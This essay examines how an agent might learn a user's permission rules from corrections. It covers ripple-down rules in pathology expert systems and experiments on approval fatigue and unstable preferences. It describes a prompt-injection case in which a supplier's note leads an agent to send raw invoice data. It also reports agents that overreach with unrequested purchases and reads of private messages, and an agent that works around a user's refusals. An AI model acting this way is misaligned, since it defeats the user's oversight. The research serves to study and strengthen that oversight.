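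Many of XCON's changes probably weren't corrections, since a new disk drive needs new rules even if all the old ones are right. Its record shows that a rulebook can handle nearly every case correctly while people constantly rewrite it. Neither a steady flow of amendments nor a falling number of questions is therefore enough to establish whether the disagreement rate is high or low.

GARVAN-ES1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, had a more stable task. From 1984 it added comments to thyroid test results to help family doctors interpret them. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, report that it produced about 6,000 interpretations a year and grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses.

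The people who maintained the system never finished their work, even though the laboratory equipment that produced the results stayed the same. Menzies (1996) reports in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* that after years of work they were still finding serious conceptual mistakes and making important additions. Simple rules became long and confusing, and Menzies reproduces one after three years of repairs.

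The growth of the rulebook fits either a straight line or a logarithmic curve. If growth is logarithmic, like the 2 ln n questions needed to learn a price limit, corrections become rarer as the rulebook nears completion, but if it is linear, they keep coming at the same rate. The institute retired GARVAN-ES1 before there was enough data to tell which was right. Menzies adds that even logarithmic growth would mean years of further work.

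Growth in the number of rules can also make a system seem more faulty than it is. Menzies cites an experiment in which Catlett trained a learning program on eleven problems, using either all the cases or a random half. The full set produced decision trees that were 53% larger on average but reduced errors by only 0.97%. Late amendments may mostly cover rare cases. A rulebook can also contain faults that rarely matter. Menzies describes five expert systems that worked well in practice despite many logical flaws, apparently because everyday cases never reached the faulty rules.

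### Justifications taken out of context

Compton and Jansen looked for the cause of these troubles in the maintenance of GARVAN-ES1. They concluded that experts never report how they reach a decision but justify it, and that the justification depends on the context in which someone asks for it. The justification is accurate in that context, and problems begin when a knowledge engineer turns it into a general rule.

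Suppose the user has chosen a $55 grinder. If asked why they didn't buy the $30 one, they might say that it has blades. If asked why they didn't wait for a sale, they might say that their old grinder has broken. Both answers are true, but neither is a complete rule for buying appliances. If the assistant recorded the second as "buy a replacement when an appliance breaks", it could order a $900 coffee machine.

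Even the person who gave the justification can forget its context. Menzies describes a study by Shaw in which geologists returned to their own rulebooks after twelve weeks, and one understood only about three-fifths of hers.

### Corrections as exceptions

Compton and Jansen's solution was a method called ripple-down rules, which keeps each justification attached to the comparison that prompted it. The expert doesn't have to state a general rule, only to say what makes one case different from another. In its basic form, the method works like this:

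1. The program starts with a default verdict for every case.
2. When a rule applies to a case, the program tries the exceptions to that rule in the order in which the expert added them. If one applies, the program tries that exception's own exceptions, and so on. The last rule that applied gives the verdict.
3. If the expert rejects the verdict, they give the right one.
4. The program retrieves the cornerstone case of the rule that caused the error, which is the case that led the expert to write that rule. It lists the differences between the two cases.
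5. The expert picks one or more differences that justify the new verdict, much as a court distinguishes a precedent.
6. The program attaches the new rule as an exception at the point where the error arose, and stores the new case as its cornerstone case.

In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule.

Suppose the shopping assistant shows each decision to its user before acting on it. Its default is to ask. Rule 1 allows it to buy any item priced at $50 or less, and the cornerstone case is the $46 grinder with $9 shipping. The user then makes three corrections.

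The assistant plans to buy a $10 cable with $45 shipping, and the user refuses. The relevant difference from the grinder is that shipping costs more than the item, and this becomes rule 2.

Next, the user requests an $8 valve with $12 shipping. Rule 2 applies, so the assistant plans to refuse, but the user's boiler is leaking. The user needs the valve this week, unlike the cable, and that difference becomes rule 3.

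Finally, the assistant plans to buy a $40 kettle, to which the shop has added a $12-a-month protection plan. The user wants the assistant to ask about such purchases. Rule 1 produced this error, so the kettle is again compared with the grinder, and the user picks the monthly charge as the difference.

| Rule | Condition | Verdict | Attached to | Cornerstone case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The item costs $50 or less | Buy | The default | Grinder, $46 plus $9 shipping |
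| 2 | Shipping costs more than the item | Refuse | Rule 1 | Cable, $10 plus $45 shipping |
| 3 | The user needs it this week | Buy | Rule 2 | Valve, $8 plus $12 shipping |
| 4 | The purchase adds a monthly charge | Ask | Rule 1, if rule 2 doesn't apply | Kettle with protection plan |

Rule 3's position limits the damage it can do. "The user needs it this week" can't authorise an urgent $900 laptop, because the assistant tries rule 3 only after rules 1 and 2 have applied. It could still authorise $500 of shipping for an urgent $8 part, since the user never mentioned a cap.

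Experts tend to write broad exceptions like this one. In a thyroid example that Gaines and Compton work through, the new patient differs from the cornerstone patient in three relevant ways, but the expert uses only the fact that the new patient is sick. When Compton rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, the rules averaged only 1.3 conditions each. Gaines and Compton take this as a sign that the expert usually made the smallest distinction that would separate the cases.

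The comparison can also reveal that the rulebook lacks a term. If it had no term for who pays for the $90 keyboard, for example, the list of differences between the office purchase and the home purchase would be empty. Gaines and Compton describe experts adding new features to the case descriptions in this situation, which a learning program with a fixed list of features can't do.

A comparison with one cornerstone case doesn't protect every earlier decision. If the user had earlier happily paid $7 to ship a $6 paperback, rule 2 would now refuse the same order. The assistant wouldn't have stored that order as a cornerstone case because it didn't prompt a rule.

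A later version of the method, multiple classification ripple-down rules, tries every exception to a rule that applies, so one case can receive several conclusions. It also checks each new rule more broadly, against all the stored cases that could reach it. The expert picks a difference between the new case and one of these stored cases, and the program drops from the comparison every stored case that this difference excludes. This repeats until the rule covers only stored cases that should receive its conclusion.

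### What pathology laboratories report

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which added comments to the results of blood and other chemical tests. Kang, Preston and Compton report in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that it went into use with about 200 rules and later grew to about 1,800. An expert added all of them without help from a knowledge engineer. The laboratory needed a programmer only to set up the data at the start.

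Pacific Knowledge Systems then sold software based on the method to other laboratories. *Evaluation of Incremental Knowledge Acquisition with Simulated Experts* (Compton and Cao, 2006) describes a customer whose 23 rulebooks contained about 16,000 rules and processed up to 14,000 patient reports a day. Pathologists needed less than a day's training and took an average of 77 seconds to add a rule. At that speed, adding 16,000 rules takes about 340 hours, or less than nine working weeks. Richards reports that the time per rule stayed at about a minute even when a rulebook contained thousands of rules.

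That is strong evidence that busy specialists can keep correcting a large rulebook this way. The corrections took little extra time because the pathologists were already checking the reports as part of their job. A user who wants an assistant to save them time doesn't already have a routine of checking its work.

Speed says little about accuracy, for which the thyroid data provide a rare comparison. Gaines and Compton report results for rulebooks built from the same 8,000 cases and tested on 1,514 later ones:

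| How the rules were made | Rules | Errors on later cases |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, as ripple-down rules | 550 | 2.8% |
| By ID3, a program that learns decision trees | 502 | 2.71% |
| By Induct, a program that learns ripple-down rules | 195 | 2.31% |

The hand-made rulebook made about 42 mistakes, seven more than the best of the others. The expert wrote each rule in response to a single error, whereas the programs could analyse all 8,000 cases together. Correcting one error at a time therefore lost little accuracy here, although the task was fixed and the diagnoses were reliable.

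Most reports of working systems have no comparison group, so they can't show how the same pathologists would have managed with another method. Gaines and Compton say that ripple-down rules sped up work on GARVAN-ES1 from about two rules a day to ten an hour. But the faster pace comes from rebuilding an existing system, which is easier than working out its content for the first time. Laboratories that tried the method and abandoned it are also less likely to appear in published reports.

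Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Compton, one of its inventors, co-wrote the thyroid comparison and both of the simulation studies described below. In his list of work, *Publications, Paul Compton*, he italicizes the papers that are not about ripple-down rules. Menzies complained in 1996 that the field as a whole had few experiments, most of them poorly controlled.

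### Simulated experts

Researchers can't easily ask a pathologist to build the same rulebook nine times, so Kang and colleagues replaced the expert with a program that gave verdicts and picked differences. They used machine learning to derive the program's rules from a complete set of cases. They did this for thyroid tests, a chess endgame and tic-tac-toe positions, presenting each set of cases in nine random orders and keeping the last quarter for testing.

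Errors on the test cases fell as corrections accumulated. In the thyroid data, the default verdict alone was wrong in 22.7% of cases. The corrected rulebooks were eventually about as accurate as those Induct produced from the same cases, though Induct was slightly ahead once the number of cases was large. Kang and colleagues compared the results by inspection and ran no statistical tests. Their multiple classification rulebooks varied less with case order than the basic kind did.

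One of the simulated experts gave sensible verdicts but picked the differences between cases at random. All its rules passed the check against stored cases, yet its rulebook was less accurate than the others. The check prevents contradictions, but a rule based on an irrelevant difference can still pass it. Unlike the grinder, the kettle has a monthly charge, and perhaps it is also red. If the user only replies "no" and the agent picks the difference itself, a rule against red kettles would pass the check.

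The more competent simulated experts had to compare a new case with an average of only two to seven stored ones before a rule was precise enough. Kang and colleagues deliberately made the task harder than usual by adding every new rule at the top level, where it could affect the most cases.

Compton and Cao varied the expert's quality in a different way. Their imaginary subject area had 20 categories, so 20 perfect rules would have covered it. A "good" expert's rules had a 20% chance of covering a case they shouldn't and a 20% chance of missing a case they should cover. For an "average" expert, both figures were 30%. The simulated system processed 100,000 cases, and the expert corrected each one it misclassified.

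Checking new rules against cornerstone cases clearly reduced the number of corrections with the average expert but made little difference with the good one. A less careful expert's corrections are more likely to break something that already worked, so the check catches more mistakes. In a related experiment with 25 categories, a "bad" expert, whose two error rates were both 40%, needed several times as many corrections as the average one.

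Compton and Cao don't claim that these numbers apply to real systems, but they suggest that checking against past cases is more important for personal and business preferences, which are less well defined than medical diagnoses. These preferences would include the ones a shopping assistant has to learn.

Both studies assume that the expert reviews every case and recognises every wrong verdict. Compton and Cao's average expert is bad at describing where a verdict applies but never gives a wrong one. With a real user, some errors would go unnoticed, and some careless verdicts would become cornerstone cases, which the program would then protect from correction.

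### Repetition, order and readability

Critics of ripple-down rules object that experts may have to enter the same knowledge repeatedly. The shopping example has this fault. Suppose the user urgently needs a $15 water filter with $20 shipping, and the shop adds a refill plan at $8 a month. Rules 1, 2 and 3 apply, so the assistant plans to buy the filter without trying rule 4. The user has to add the exception for monthly charges again, this time under rule 3.

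The order of the cases matters, as it does with precedents. If the kettle had come before the cable, the assistant would have tried the rule about monthly charges first and asked about the filter.

Multiple classification rules largely solve this problem. For the filter, the assistant would reach both "buy" and "ask", and a fixed priority for "ask" would settle the conflict. Kang and colleagues found that this kind of rulebook usually needed fewer corrections than the basic kind, probably because useful rules were no longer confined to one branch. The expert can still have to make the same repair in several places when more than one rule leads to the same wrong conclusion. Richards notes that commercial versions automatically copy the first repair to the other places.

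The hand-made thyroid rulebook still had some redundancy. It had almost three times as many rules as Induct's version, partly because Induct put more conditions in each rule. Using all 9,514 thyroid cases, Induct produced rules with 478 conditions in total, compared with 731 in the hand-made set. The extra length hardly matters for a program that applies the rules in a fraction of a second.

It matters more to a person who wants to read the rules. Rule 3 on its own seems to let the assistant buy anything the user needs this week. To learn what it permits, the user has to follow the path from rule 1 through rule 2. Software can display the path for any single decision, and a pathologist correcting one report needs nothing more. But a user who wants to know everything the assistant may do without asking would have to read every path. That also makes it harder to spot a dangerous rule and think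 of a counterexample.

Gaines and Compton propose a periodic clean-up in which a program such as Induct derives a smaller rulebook from the cases once enough have accumulated. The expert can then go on correcting it in the usual way. For a shopping assistant, this would require a record of ordinary purchases the user has confirmed as well as the cornerstone cases. The cornerstone cases are mostly past mistakes, so a rulebook derived from them alone would have the sampling bias described earlier.

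### When the old cases go out of date

Gaines and Compton also examined 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990. They divided the cases into eight successive blocks, used Induct to learn rules from each block, and tested them on the others. Rules from the first block were wrong on 4.3% of the second block, 10.4% of the fourth and 14.1% of the fifth. Rules from the fifth block were much more accurate, with error rates of 3.9%, 4.3% and 3.9% on the next three blocks.

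The sharpest break came in 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures as work on the expert system began. The rules had been accurate for the old procedures but not for the new ones. Some of GARVAN-ES1's early growth may therefore have been an adjustment to the new procedures, which makes it harder to describe its task as static. The later blocks were much more stable, so changes in practice are less likely to explain the amendments people were still making years later.

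Cornerstone cases can slow this kind of adjustment. Suppose the user moves to a remote island and now accepts shipping that costs more than the item. The $10 cable is still on file as a refusal, so any rule that would allow it fails the check. Compton and Cao mention that in practice an expert may let a new rule override a stored case, though their simulation left this out. The assistant could show the user the old cable order and ask whether they would still refuse it. If the user has changed their mind, the assistant should retire the case along with the rule.

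### Cases unlike any before

Ripple-down rules depend on someone noticing a wrong verdict, which becomes less likely once a laboratory stops reading every report. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Guide v8.0* (2017) describes a safeguard in which an expert must approve the first report of each kind before the laboratory releases it. The expert may then automate the release of some or all identical reports.

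Beamtree's *White Paper Auto Validation RippleDown BMT* (2023) reports results from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. Their 185 rulebooks processed over 7.5 million reports, and 85.4% went out without a manual check. The remaining 1.1 million averaged about 500 per laboratory per day. The 85.4% measures coverage and doesn't show how many of the released reports a pathologist would have changed.

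A conclusion that was right for earlier patients can also be wrong for a patient unlike them. Richards describes an attempt to catch such cases by recording the range of features that had occurred with each conclusion. If a new patient fell outside that range, the system warned the pathologist that its conclusion might be wrong. The designers had to add filters to suppress pointless warnings, such as one about a value for ovulation in a male patient. A shopping assistant could keep a similar record for rule 1. If it had used the rule only for household goods from local shops, it would ask before applying it to a $40 medicine from abroad, even though the price is within the limit.

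The alternative is to ask the expert about unusual cases in advance. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* cautions that most possible combinations of data may never occur, and that experts' answers become speculative when a case is outside their experience. The same applies to invented comparison cases that an assistant might show its user before it writes an amendment. A user can easily judge a $10 item with $45 shipping, but one who has never leased a car may be mostly guessing about an imaginary lease. The assistant would do better to mark such an answer as provisional and ask again when a real lease comes up.

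## Experiments on how carefully people answer repeated questions

Users are usually in the middle of something else when an agent asks them a question, unlike the pathologists who corrected expert systems as part of their job. Answering "yes" is the quickest way for users to get back to what they were doing. Three experiments from 2026 measured how people answer such questions.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

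Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of the three experiments. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

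Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the classifier that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a tester as a second check would have caught about 5% of its misses.

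The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own code and a deleted database wouldn't have harmed them. If their pay depended on finishing the session, they also had a reason to click through. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a developer would protect a company's live systems.

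The decline within sessions is harder to explain by incentives, because they were the same at the start and the end. But testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so part of the fall from 17% to 5% could be due to differences between testers.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The test suited the classifier, which Anthropic designed to block clearly dangerous commands. Catching a purchase that only this user would object to is a different problem. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than asking users to approve every action, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists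 malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

Ting Yan had no employer or institution sponsoring the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, and preregistered it, which means recording the planned analysis before collecting data. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. Each participant used one of three designs:

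- With case-by-case approval, they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With model review, a language model let 8 actions run and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all the overreach.
- With standing rules, they first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants blocked 59.6% of overreach with case-by-case approval and 53.9% with model review, while standing rules and the participants who wrote them together blocked 39.6%. After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The corresponding 14.5-point gap from model review was not statistically significant after correction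 for multiple comparisons.

Only 26 of the 140 rules decided anything in advance, 16 with "never" and 10 with "allow". The other 114 were "ask" rules, which sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Just 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

| Overreach action | Approved, case by case | Approved, model review | Approved, standing rules |
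|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column leaves out anyone whose rule was "never", so it overstates how permissive that group was. That omission explains only part of the difference. When the actions that "never" rules blocked are included, 60% of the group's overreach actions still went ahead, compared with 40% under case-by-case approval.

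Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited 19 more for standing rules alone, bringing that group to 35. If these later recruits happened to be more permissive, they would have exaggerated the effect. However, among the first 94 participants, the gap between standing rules and case-by-case approval was larger than in the full sample, at 25.0 points. The confidence interval is wide, from 9.8 to 40.2 points, because only 16 of those people had standing rules.

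The experiment can't establish why people with standing rules approved more, though they may have felt that the rules already protected them. Participants reported feeling a similarly high level of control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

Participants approved 24 of 56 prompts about actions for which they had chosen "never" in a questionnaire before the task. This is the most worrying result for an agent that learns from answers, because each approval, whether considered or hasty, could have become a lasting permission.

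With case-by-case approval, these participants allowed 94% of necessary actions and only 40% of overreaching ones, so they weren't clicking blindly. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but their job was easier. They saw 18 prompts in plain language, and more than a third of those deserved a refusal.

### What people do with fuller information

A careful reader can also approve the wrong thing if the prompt leaves out important information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw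 invoice rows.

The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half the requests violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt, with 20 people per type. The first type gave a short description of the action, and the second gave its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps to those details. The fourth, a linked version, presented the same facts as the log but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

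| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked version | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from organising it was uncertain. Unsafe approvals were an adjusted 7.9 points lower with the last prompt than with the one before it, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The linked version also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as participants approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they had the log or the linked version.

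Fuller prompts also made people refuse more legitimate requests, which matters more when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people approve at the rates in the table. Replacing the short description with the linked version would prevent about three unsafe approvals, but it would also cause about 58 more needless refusals and take nearly five more hours of the user's time. That may be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for shipping charges.

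The rates would probably change as well. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare, but half the requests their volunteers saw contained one. They also didn't preregister the analysis, and each prompt had only 20 users. The experiment is good evidence that short prompts leave out what people need to know, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone would keep reading long ones after a month.

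### Tired, or used to the prompt?

People might answer later questions badly because they are tired or because they have stopped looking at the questions. Survey researchers have studied tiredness for decades, often with choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between options such as a slow free road and a fast toll road. If answers become more random as the survey goes on, travel times and tolls explain less of what people choose.

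The results conflict. In *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments* (Savage and Waldman, 2008), people who answered questions about high-speed internet services by post stayed consistent throughout, but the quality of online answers declined. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) re-examined fatigue using data from five studies in which each person made 8 to 16 choices. Daly had co-written the 1994 paper that researchers most often cite as evidence of fatigue. The surveys presented the choices in random order, so a run of hard questions near the end couldn't be mistaken for fatigue.

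Hess and colleagues found no clear decline in any of the five. In some groups the answers became more consistent, which suggests that people were learning how to answer. One Danish group favoured the left-hand option so strongly in the first question that travel time had no significant effect on their choice, but the habit quickly faded. A user's first few answers to an agent may likewise be among the least reliable.

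Much longer surveys seem to tire people. Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, randomised the order of questions in face-to-face surveys that lasted two to three hours. An extra hour made respondents 10% to 64% more likely to skip a question and lowered reported food spending by 25%. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, found that people rated job tasks lower when the tasks came later in a survey. By contrast, *Survey ordering and the measurement of welfare* describes a newer experiment in which question order had no effect in the full sample, although some groups reported more assets when the question came early.

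Answering a dozen questions in one sitting therefore doesn't necessarily exhaust people. But answering was the respondents' whole task, and either option in a choice experiment takes one click. A permission prompt interrupts other work, and refusing it may mean finding another way to finish the job. Most choice experiments also test for random answers, whereas the danger with permission prompts is that people consistently favour "yes".

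Research on computer warnings is a closer match. Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring, and it can affect someone who isn't tired. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* to show that activity in visual areas drops sharply the second time a person sees a warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people over a five-day working week for *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Attention to the warnings fell during each day and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined overall.

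The same researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed phone apps and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing, with a new colour, a symbol or a small movement. The university's summary, BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), reports a 20% improvement.

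Vance and colleagues also review two experiments by Bravo-Lillo and others that resemble Anthropic's. In the first, people saw the same message many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed immediately. In the second, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed the change to a third. These researchers were not selling a coding agent, and their results make Anthropic's low figure for human reviewers more believable.

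Habits also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments in which routine notifications made people less responsive to security warnings. This can happen even to people who can tell the two apart. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010), a field experiment with 80,000 users of a privacy tool, found that the more a request looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. An agent will probably have a similar problem if it asks about a subscription in the same window it uses for shipping charges.

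### What an approval says about the user's wishes

These figures show how much an agent can learn from a "yes". Suppose an action is equally likely to be one the user wants or one they would reject on reflection. If people approve a share *a* of wanted actions and a share *b* of unwanted ones, the chance that an approved action is wanted is

a / (a + b)

An agent that learned nothing from the answer would stay at 50%. Anthropic didn't publish an approval rate for the study's harmless commands, so the first two rows below assume the best case, in which testers approved all of them.

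| Experiment | Wanted actions approved | Unwanted actions approved | Chance that an approved action is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early in a session | At most 100% | About 83% | At most 55% |
| Anthropic, after 50 prompts | At most 100% | About 95% | At most 51% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 63% |
| Yan, case by case | 94.1% | 40.3% | 70% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked version | 85.8% | 24.2% | 78% |

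After 50 prompts, an approval is almost no evidence that the user wanted the action. Refusals are more reliable, because someone who says "no" has usually noticed something wrong. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the same calculation gives an 84% chance that a refused action was unwanted, with either the short description or the linked version.

A rulebook built from such answers tends to permit too much. Suppose the shopping assistant asks its user about 200 new kinds of purchase in its first year, and the user would reject 40 of them on reflection. If the user refuses unwanted purchases as rarely as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 35 of the 40 become permissions. If the user also wrongly refuses 3% of the other 160, the rulebook gains about 5 mistaken prohibitions. The two kinds of error don't cancel out. The user is likely to notice and correct a mistaken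 prohibition, because it stops the assistant from buying something they want. After a mistaken permission, the assistant stops asking about that kind of purchase, so the mistake becomes a silent error.

Repeating a question and taking the majority answer helps when people are usually right and their errors are independent, but it makes mistakes more likely when people are usually wrong. If the user says "yes" to an unwanted purchase 86% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will be "yes" 98% of the time, and the agent would be more confident in a rule that was more likely to be wrong.

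In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners why they approve permission requests, interviewing 18 and then surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Interviewees gave familiar prompts, the number of requests and deadlines as reasons. These answers are self-reported, and the sample may over-represent people with strong opinions. The true figures could well be higher, since few people like to call themselves careless.

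Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" should not by themselves count as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. Yan is more hopeful and suggests that a system could look for patterns in repeated approvals and offer a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For example, after the user approves several messages to one colleague, it could propose allowing messages to that colleague only. The two positions are compatible if the confirmation makes people think, but users could click through a prompt such as "Always allow this?" as reflexively as they did the earlier ones.

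Refusals can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. "No" can mean that the agent mustn't read a particular password file, or that it mustn't do anything that requires the password. An agent that records only the first meaning may leave the user's real objection out of the rulebook.

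### Fewer, fuller or grouped questions

Users who get too many prompts may switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Asking less often and explaining more would address both problems, but reading the explanations would take up some of the time users save by answering fewer prompts.

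At the median times in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a linked prompt takes about twice as long as a short one. For the same effort, an agent can therefore ask a full question about half its cases or a short question about all of them. Suppose it chooses the half and goes ahead with the rest. If the half it asks about contains a share *s* of the unsafe actions, the share of unsafe actions that go ahead is

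0.242s + (1 − s)

Asking short questions about everything lets 55% of unsafe actions through. Fuller questions do better only if *s* is above 59%. An agent that picks its questions at random has an *s* of 50% and lets 62% through, so it would do better to ask short questions about everything. An agent that can spot 80% of the unsafe actions lets only 39% through. The 59% threshold would be lower if people answered more carefully when prompts were rare, as the habituation studies suggest they would.

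Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model to determine when an agent should pause for a user check during a long task. They designed it to save time, based on how long each check takes and how long it takes to redo work after an undetected mistake. In a trial with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The trial supports well-timed checks, but it did not compare them with constant prompts or show that people answered them more thoughtfully.

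Another option is to group questions. Yan's standing rules did this by having people give four answers in advance instead of many later. The rules cut the average number of prompts during the day from 18.0 to 10.9, but the saving in total time, about 13 seconds, could have been due to chance. The "ask" rules moved most of the decisions back into the day. Asking people to approve whole plans looks more promising. In ordinary use, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People can object to a plan's method as well as its safety, so the gap doesn't measure care alone.

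An agent could instead save its proposed amendments for a weekly review. It would still need a one-off answer whenever a purchase couldn't wait, but that answer wouldn't become a rule until the user had seen it beside other cases. Answering ten proposals in one sitting would be more like a choice experiment than an interruption, and Hess and colleagues' results suggest that most people could answer that many without their answers getting worse.

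The layout of the review would matter too. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomised the design of cookie banners and found that hiding an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted people towards options that were easier to reach. A weekly list with a large "approve all" button would probably collect the same reflexive approvals as a stream of prompts, and collect them faster. Narrowing a proposed rule, or telling the agent to keep asking, should take no more clicks than accepting the rule.

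## Experiments on whether people's answers and standards stay the same

Many people in the previous experiments approved requests with little thought. But even a user who reads every question carefully may not have a fixed rule in mind for the loop to converge on. A user with a fixed rule would give the same verdict on the same case, however the agent words the question and whenever it asks.

### Different questions, different preferences

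Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked 261 male students to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning, and the other offered a bigger prize. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give an example:

- a 97% chance of winning $4, otherwise a loss of $1
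- a 31% chance of winning $16, otherwise a loss of $1.50

Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students to choose between two bets, each worth about $3.90 on average, and to put a price on each. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one, so no single ranking fits both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, which favours the bet with the bigger prize. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

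Repeating a question may not reveal that a person's answers to different questions conflict. Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had chosen the same bet over another all three times. He had also priced the bet he chose at 400 points every time, but the one he rejected at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with his answers. A shopping assistant could have the same problem if it sometimes asks "Which grinder do you want?" and sometimes "What's the most you'd pay for this one?" The answers could support different rules, and the user would confirm each rule if asked the same question again.

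An irrelevant number can also affect what people say they would pay. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which such numbers, sometimes taken from a participant's social security number, strongly influenced the first value people placed on familiar products and simple experiences. Later valuations were sensible relative to the first, so people still valued better products more highly. The effect didn't fade as people gained experience with a product. Later experiments have found effects of different sizes on prices, so the size of the effect in ordinary shopping is uncertain.

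If the effect does occur, the first price an assistant mentions could influence many of the user's later answers. Those answers would be consistent with one another, so checking them against cornerstone cases would not reveal a problem. A user's consistency is therefore weak evidence that their first answer reflected what they wanted.

### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some tested whether people judge causing harm to be worse than allowing it. The order affected the verdicts of all three groups by a similar amount. It also substantially influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

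That second result matters more for a rulebook. If an assistant asks about several purchases and then has the user confirm a general rule, the order of the purchases might affect which rule the user endorses. The confirmed rule may therefore be no more reliable than any single answer.

More thought may not make people's answers more consistent. In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario, but this didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected.

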